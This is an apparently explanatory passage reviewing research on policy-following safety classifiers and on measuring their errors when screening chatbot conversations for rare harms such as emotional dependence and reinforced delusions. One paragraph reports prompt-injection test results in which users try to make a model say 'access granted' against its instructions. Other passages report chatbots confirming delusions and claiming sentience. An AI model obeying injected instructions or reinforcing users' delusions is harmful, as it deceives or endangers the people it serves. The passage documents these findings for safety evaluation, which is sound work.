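A model may give the right verdict because the reply looks harmful, without using the policy. Li and colleagues tested for this on DynaBench. For each conversation that broke a rule, they deleted that rule from the policy. The remaining rules did not forbid the reply, so the correct verdict became "safe".

Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues had trained to follow policies, did so in only 36%. In most cases it apparently applied a general standard of what chatbots shouldn't do. The comparison may be unfair to DynaGuard, because Qwen3-4B misses most violations even with the full policy, and it isn't clear whether the percentages include cases that Qwen3-4B had labeled safe from the start.

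The order of the rules also affected accuracy, although it shouldn't have. On another dataset, DynaGuard-8B was 81.7% accurate with the rules in their original order but averaged 74.2% when Li and colleagues rearranged them. Training on policies can evidently make a model rely on where the relevant rule usually appears.

Both checks are easy to repeat and need no labels. The developer of the dependence screen could take replies that the model flags, delete the rule about replacing other people from the policy, and see whether the model still flags them. If it does, it is reacting to something else, perhaps any mention of loneliness, and rewording the rule probably won't change much.

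### The price of reasoning

Written reasoning can make verdicts more accurate, but it slows a screen down. Li and colleagues looked for a compromise. A language model normally writes one token, reads it back and continues. Their model, LPG, skips the writing for ten steps. At each step $t$, the software takes the model's internal vector $h_t$ and converts it directly into the next input:

$$e_{t+1}=\text{Proj}(h_t)$$

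The model uses four of its ten steps to work out what the user wants and six to compare the text with the policy. It then outputs a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". During training, the model must be able to reconstruct a summary of a larger model's written reasoning from the vectors from these steps.

On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, the model was 68.1% accurate without any reasoning, 72.2% with the ten hidden steps and 73.1% with full written reasoning. The hidden steps thus provided about four fifths of the accuracy gain from written reasoning. They took 0.87 seconds per text, against about 4.2 for written reasoning. Processing a million replies one at a time on one graphics processor would therefore take ten days instead of 48. With hidden steps, however, a reviewer learns only which rule the model identified as broken, not why.

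LPG's training included 13,500 DynaBench conversations, so DynaBench's rules were not new to it in the way that a new harm would be. Results from Hoover and colleagues hint at how training affects performance on unfamiliar harms. Qwen3-4B trained on DynaBench labels alone scored 75.9 on DynaBench and 53.2 on WildGuard. When they added written reasoning and reinforcement learning to the training, it scored 75.4 and 68.0. The extra training didn't help with the kind of rules the model had practised, but it added about 15 points on harmful replies. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning.

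A model may also need less reasoning after this training. DynaGuard-8B scored 73.1 on DynaBench when it wrote out its reasoning and 72.5 when it answered directly. A company could have the model answer directly when checking each reply and request an explanation only for the replies it flags.

### Who interprets the rules

People also argue over policies and revise them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) discusses what happens to this process when a platform or community puts its rules in a prompt. The workshop paper makes an argument about moderating human posts and reports no experiment, so it does not measure how well a model applies community rules.

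The technical part of the argument is that a moderation policy is only one of several sets of instructions a model receives, and the developer's instructions take priority. The rules a community writes are therefore requests that the developer can override, even if the community thinks they are firm. For example, no wording of Bluesky's policy could override the Google filter behind Gemini's refusals in the Bluesky study.

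Neumann and colleagues also point to prompt injection, in which a text contains instructions meant to change the model's behaviour. OpenAI's results suggest that training on policies doesn't solve this problem. In a chat test where the user tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b resisted 73% of attempts and the smaller model 51%. The general models they came from resisted 78% and 64%. A screened reply could also contain such an instruction, for example if the user had asked the assistant to repeat it.

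Volunteer moderators learn how a rule works by applying it to difficult posts, and they use that knowledge when they revise the rule. Neumann and colleagues expect moderators to lose this expertise if a model takes over the work. They also expect communities to start rewording rules to suit the model, so that what a community forbids would depend partly on what the model can recognise. Neumann and colleagues recommend testing how much verdicts change with the wording of the prompt, giving people a way to appeal, and using models only to assist human decisions.

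The loss of expertise is plausible, but none of these studies measured it. The Bluesky disagreements show why human discussion is still necessary. Two models can reach opposite verdicts and each quote a rule in support, so a person has to decide which rule takes precedence.

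## Screening real conversations for new harms and measuring the errors

Researchers can count a classifier's errors on a benchmark because every item has a gold label. A company that screens live conversations has labels for almost none of them, so people have to read a sample to estimate how many flags are wrong and how many harmful replies the classifier missed.

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, the internal tool OpenAI modelled gpt-oss-safeguard on. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When the company launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

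Running Safety Reasoner on everything would be slow and expensive, so for biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select the content on that subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. The fast classifiers need high recall, because Safety Reasoner does not review anything they miss. If they catch 95% of harmful replies and Safety Reasoner recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. This design may suit emotional dependence less well than biology, since a user can come to depend on an assistant while talking about almost anything.

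OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations Safety Reasoner has screened, how often it finds violations, or how many human labels OpenAI uses to check its live decisions. OpenAI's account shows that a company can run a policy-reading classifier at scale, but the error rate on real traffic is unknown.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe a screen of conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in much more detail. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe "reality distortion potential" if the assistant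 confirms a user's delusions. They also rated four risk factors, including "reliance and dependency", which is close to the example of emotional dependence. Its severe level describes users who can't get through the day without the assistant.

The sample consisted of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, using written definitions with examples. It found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

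To check these ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations with seven ratings each, which made 350 comparisons. Opus matched the person's rating exactly in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. The 96% is less reassuring than it sounds because it would include any moderate cases that Opus rated as severe, and such errors directly inflate the 0.076%. A program that always answered "mild" would also be within one level on every item except the severe ones.

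The 50 conversations came from user feedback data, and the researchers included extra cases that an earlier classifier had rated severe. This is a reasonable way to test whether Opus recognises severe cases, but it can't show how often Opus rates an ordinary conversation as severe. That error rate matters because severe cases are so rare. If Opus made this mistake in only 0.038% of conversations, half of the reported cases would be false alarms. Fifty conversations are far too few to detect an error rate that low.

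The paper's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty. It estimates that a distorted belief had apparently taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. That is the interval for about 720 cases in 1.5 million conversations if every classification is correct. The researchers had refined this classifier until it agreed with them on a handful of positive examples. They argue that if it were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many while searching for those examples. This is good evidence against a false-positive rate of several per cent, but much weaker evidence against one of 0.02%.

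Checking was limited partly for privacy reasons. Nobody read the conversations in the main sample, and the researchers worked from a model's summaries of groups of similar conversations. In these summaries, they found that the classifier had clearly misapplied the category "authority projection", which was meant for users who treat the assistant as their superior. In the second most common type of flagged conversation, users did the reverse, making the assistant call them "Master" or act as a servant. One more sentence in the definition might fix this. The researchers couldn't use summaries of flagged conversations to find the ones the classifier had missed.

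### Reinforced delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They wrote definitions and examples for 28 kinds of message. One covers chatbot messages that endorse an implausible belief the user seems to hold sincerely, rather than as fiction or metaphor. Gemini 3 Flash scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each definition. The cut-off was 7 for most categories and 9 for those about self-harm and violence.

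The classifier found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. These rates come from people whose chats had already gone badly wrong, so they can't show how common such messages are among chatbot users in general.

Three people rated each of 560 messages, ten flagged and ten random ones for each category. The kappa between the classifier and the majority of raters was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the raters themselves. But ten flagged messages are too few to estimate precision well for any one category. If people confirm seven out of ten, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 35% to 93%. Agreement between the classifier and raters also varied widely by category, with a kappa of only 0.08 for chatbots that misrepresent their own abilities.

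Two of the researchers read every message flagged in the two most sensitive categories. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). This removed the false alarms from the final counts, but the counts still omit messages that the classifier failed to flag, and a cut-off of nine makes such misses more likely. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review.

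### Emotional overreliance

The work closest to the developer's screen for dependence is *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026). It defines emotional overreliance as reliance on an AI that becomes "increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive, or autonomy-reducing", and divides it into 14 behaviours that a user's message can show, such as turning to the AI for comfort or letting it decide whether an emotional reaction is justified.

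They applied these definitions to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Three to five people, rather than a classifier, labelled each conversation. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations and in 9.8% of the users' 12,726 messages. The most frequent behaviour was sharing details of one's private life, which is little cause for concern by itself. Signs of harm linked to the relationship with the AI appeared in 10.5% of conversations.

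Nguyen and colleagues then tested how well three open language models could reproduce the labels. Each behaviour had its own yes/no prompt, and some versions included seven labelled examples from other users. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one of 24 combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.70 and a macro-F1 of 0.80. The best combination was zero-shot for only one of the 12. The researchers chose the best combination using the same labels they used for scoring, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. For one behaviour, all 27 examples came from two conversations, so an F1 of 0.96 may only mean that those two people's messages were easy to recognise.

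None of the combinations found any examples of the two rarest behaviours, which were returning to the AI compulsively (one example) and feeling no need to talk to other people (five examples). The second failure is worrying for the developer, whose definition is about relying on the assistant "in place of other people". Five examples are too few to prove that models can't detect this behaviour, and the developer wants to classify the assistant's replies, not the user's messages. But a classifier that does well on overreliance in general may still miss the part that matters most.

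### What rarity does to precision

The tests by Nguyen and colleagues contained one positive example for every four negatives. They warn that precision would be different at natural rates. If a share $\pi$ of texts is harmful, and a classifier has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless texts, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

If a classifier has 80% precision and recall in a test where one text in five is positive, its false-positive rate is 5%. In the companion conversations, people turned to the AI for comfort in 178 messages, or 1.4%. At that rate, the same classifier would have a precision of about 18%. The actual drop might be smaller, because half of the negatives in the test showed some other kind of overreliance and were probably harder to classify than ordinary messages.

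Suppose the developer screens a million replies, of which 0.1% encourage dependence. The screen has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, which would be very good for a new category.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4.3% of the flags are correct. At one minute per flag, reviewers would need 348 hours to find 900 harmful replies. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct at the same recall.

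A slower, more thorough classifier could check the flagged replies, as Safety Reasoner does. If it kept 90% of the harmful replies and 5% of the false alarms, reviewers would receive 810 harmful replies and 999 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 45% and recall would fall to 81%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the harmless replies it checks are ones the first classifier got wrong, and the two may make similar mistakes.

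### Estimating how much the screen misses

The developer can measure precision fairly easily by labeling a random sample of flags. A sample of 400 would contain about 17 harmful replies, which gives a 95% interval for precision of roughly 2.7% to 6.7%. This estimate is imprecise but enough to show that most flags are false alarms.

Missed cases are much harder to measure because they are spread so thinly. Suppose people check 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies and find nothing harmful. If the share of harmful replies among the unflagged ones is $m$, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

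$$(1-m)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 replies, $m$ could be as high as 0.1%, which would mean about 979 missed cases among the 979,120 unflagged replies. Recall could then be as low as 900/(900 + 979), or 48%.

In this example, the classifier misses 100 harmful replies, and a sample of 3,000 unflagged replies has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Finding none is therefore the most likely result, but it is consistent with a recall of either 90% or 48%. To show that recall is at least 80%, people would have to read about 13,000 unflagged replies without finding a harmful one. Even if the true recall is 90%, a sample of that size would contain a harmful reply about three quarters of the time, so the developer would probably need to read more.

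*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) shows how to include unflagged items in a review. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to screen a larger collection for mental health conversations. Three clinicians then reviewed every conversation that the model had marked as relevant or borderline, along with 150 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. Hiding this is good practice because reviewers who know that a model flagged something may be more inclined to agree. If more than 5% of those 150 turned out to be relevant, a second model would search the rest again.

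A limit of 5% is reasonable for a common subject such as mental health, but useless for the dependence screen. If 5% of the unflagged replies were harmful, that would be almost 49,000 replies, nearly 50 times the total number of harmful replies in the example. Even finding none in a sample of 150 would be consistent with a miss rate of 2%.

The developer can find more missed cases by sampling replies that scored just below the cut-off. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed replies are among the 20,000 with the highest scores in the unflagged group. A sample of 3,000 from those 20,000 would contain about 12 of them. This shows what kinds of reply the screen narrowly misses, and whether a lower cut-off would catch them. It doesn't help with harmful replies that score close to zero, such as a kind of dependence the model doesn't recognise. User complaints and test cases written by hand may reveal those,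 but not how many there are.

### Estimating the rate from a few human labels

The share of replies that a classifier flags can be a very poor estimate of how common the harm is. In the example, the screen flags 2.1% of replies when only 0.1% are harmful. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) has a milder version of this problem. It classified conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by whether users were asking, doing or expressing something, and one author labelled 194 conversations by hand. The classifier found 78% of the "expressing" conversations, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled "expressing" belonged in that class. It therefore assigned the label about 2.2 times as often as it should have (0.78/0.35). The paper treats the classifier's figure as an upper bound. Both percentages could be based on as few as nine "expressing" conversations, so the factor of 2.2 is very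 uncertain.

A developer can correct the count by sampling flagged and unflagged replies separately. If $\hat P$ is the precision found in the flagged sample, $\hat m$ is the miss rate found in the unflagged sample, and $N_F$ and $N_U$ are the sizes of the two groups, the estimated number of harmful replies is

$$\hat H=N_F\,\hat P+N_U\,\hat m$$

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many model labels with a few human ones. The model labels all $N$ replies, with $f(x)=1$ for a flag and 0 otherwise. People label a random sample of $n$ replies, with $y=1$ for harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimated rate is

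$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j-f(x_j)\bigr)$$

The estimate is the share of all replies that the model flagged plus the average difference between the human and model labels (human minus model) in a sample. Suppose the model flags 2.09% of all replies. In a sample of 3,000, the model flags 63 and people find three harmful. The average difference is −60/3,000, or −2.00%, so the estimate is 0.09%.

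The estimate is right on average even if the model is bad, but the size of the model's errors affects how precise it is. An approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n}}$$

If the model is nearly always right, $y-f$ is nearly always zero, and a small human sample is enough. When the harm is rare, false alarms can make $y-f$ vary more than $y$ does. The developer can reduce this problem by multiplying $f$ by a weight in both parts of the estimate. The best weight in this example is about 0.04, so each flag counts as about 4% of a harmful reply.

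The table compares the methods' approximate margins of error, in percentage points, for 3,000 human labels and a screen with the same 90% recall and 2% false-positive rate.

| Method | Harm in 0.1% of replies | Category in 10% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels from a random sample, without the model | ±0.11 | ±1.07 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.50 | ±0.60 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±0.11 | ±0.56 |
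| 1,500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged replies | ±0.05 | ±0.52 |

For the common category, prediction-powered inference is as good as having about three times as many human labels. For the rare harm, the basic version of the method is worse than using the human labels alone, and the weighted version barely helps.

The margin of ±0.05 for separate samples is too optimistic for the rare harm. Separate samples look best because half of the labels go to the small group of replies that contains most of the harmful ones, but a sample of 1,500 unflagged replies will usually contain no missed cases. Even if it contains none, 0.2% of all unflagged replies could still be harmful, and the true rate of harm could be almost 0.3%. Separate samples are good at establishing a minimum rate of harm, but establishing a maximum requires reading many replies.

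All of these methods need random samples of the replies for which the developer wants to estimate the rate of harm. The 50 conversations used to check the Claude ratings wouldn't be suitable, because they came from user feedback and included a disproportionate number of severe cases. Sampling single messages can also make an estimate look more precise than it is, because harmful messages can cluster in a few conversations. Five of the 114 companion conversations, for example, contained 61% of all the messages with signs of overreliance. It is safer to sample whole conversations or users and calculate the margin of error from those.

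The developer also shouldn't measure errors on the labels they used to improve the prompt. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports that agreement between a classifier and two people, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.85 on the conversations used to develop the classifier and 0.61 on new ones. The two people had discussed their disagreements about the development set, which may explain part of the drop. Labels from reviewed flags are still useful for training, where 500 labels made a big difference for Jev, but the developer then needs new labels to measure the result.

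### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Having a second model check the first is less tedious than reading thousands of replies. Sharma and colleagues used Opus to check Haiku, the small model that removed irrelevant conversations, by running both on 5,000 conversations from user feedback. Haiku removed 12% of the conversations in which Opus found something moderate or severe, and the researchers conclude that Haiku retains almost 90% of relevant conversations.

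This measures how far Haiku agrees with Opus. If Opus identified only 60 of 100 relevant conversations and Haiku kept 53 of those 60, measured recall would be 88%. True recall could be as low as 53%, since the test excludes the 40 that Opus missed. The feedback data also differed from ordinary traffic. Haiku removed 78% of the feedback conversations, compared with 93% of the main sample.

Agreement between models is convincing only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a million replies include 1,000 harmful ones. Three models correctly flag the same 900, but all three also mistake a certain kind of sympathetic reply for encouragement of dependence. If such replies make up 1% of the harmless ones, the models will unanimously flag all 9,990 of them, and only about 8% of the unanimous flags will be correct. If each model instead wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, independently of the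 others, only about eight harmless replies would be flagged by all three.

Real models do make the same mistakes. The three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested all failed to flag the six messages with the two rarest behaviours, so a developer who compared their answers on those messages would have found no disagreement. But models that agree can also be right. In the software study, some of the gold labels that every zero-shot combination contradicted were doubtful. People have to read the texts to find out whether the models are right.

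### When more than one answer is reasonable

Human labels aren't always a reliable standard either. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed, and for some replies both answers may be defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects tests of model judges, which are language models that rate the outputs of other AI systems. These tests usually make people choose a single answer. The alternative is to let them mark every answer they consider reasonable, and the paper calls these answers a response set.

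Forcing a choice can favour the worse judge, as in this invented example. Of 100 replies, 20 clearly encourage dependence, 50 clearly don't, and 30 are ambiguous. People find both "yes" and "no" reasonable for the ambiguous replies, but choose "no" if they have to pick one. Judge A gets eight of the clear replies wrong and accepts only "no" for the ambiguous ones. Judge B gets all the clear replies right and accepts both answers for the ambiguous ones, but chooses "yes" if it has to pick one.

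| | Agreement with people when both must choose | Agreement on whether "yes" is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 92% | 62% |
| Judge B | 70% | 100% |

Judge B is the better choice for a developer who wants to send reviewers every reply that might reasonably count as harmful, but the usual test would select judge A. The judges differ so much in that test because people and judge B break ties in opposite directions, which is unrelated to how well judge B interprets the replies.

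Guerdan and colleagues describe this habit of breaking ties with a single number, $\beta$. It is the probability that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one:

$$\beta=P(\text{positive answer is in the response set}\mid\text{negative answer chosen})$$

If people choose "harmful" for a share $p$ of replies, and would accept "harmful" as reasonable for a share $\beta$ of the rest, then the total share for which they would accept it is $p+\beta(1-p)$. Even a small $\beta$ can greatly change the result when a harm is rare, though it makes little difference when the harm is common. With $p$ at 0.1% and $\beta$ at 1%, the share rises to about 1.1%, eleven times as high. So when a company reports that 0.1% of replies are harmful, the figure may depend heavily on how its raters label replies they are unsure about.

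The researchers tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Judges selected with forced-choice tests performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The models also broke ties very differently, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries. On that task, one common measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error of that estimate.

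The study's main weakness is that it has no real response sets from people. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of values for the human $\beta$, based on those they had measured in the models. They also assumed that $\beta$ is the same for every item in a task, whereas people are surely more willing to accept a second answer for an ambiguous reply than for a clear one. The result shows that using forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

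Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the ambiguity where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and defining exactly when to use it. Where ambiguity remains, the developer doesn't have to collect response sets for every item. In the experiments, asking for both a single choice and a response set on 100 items was enough to correct the remaining forced-choice labels almost as well as with complete information.
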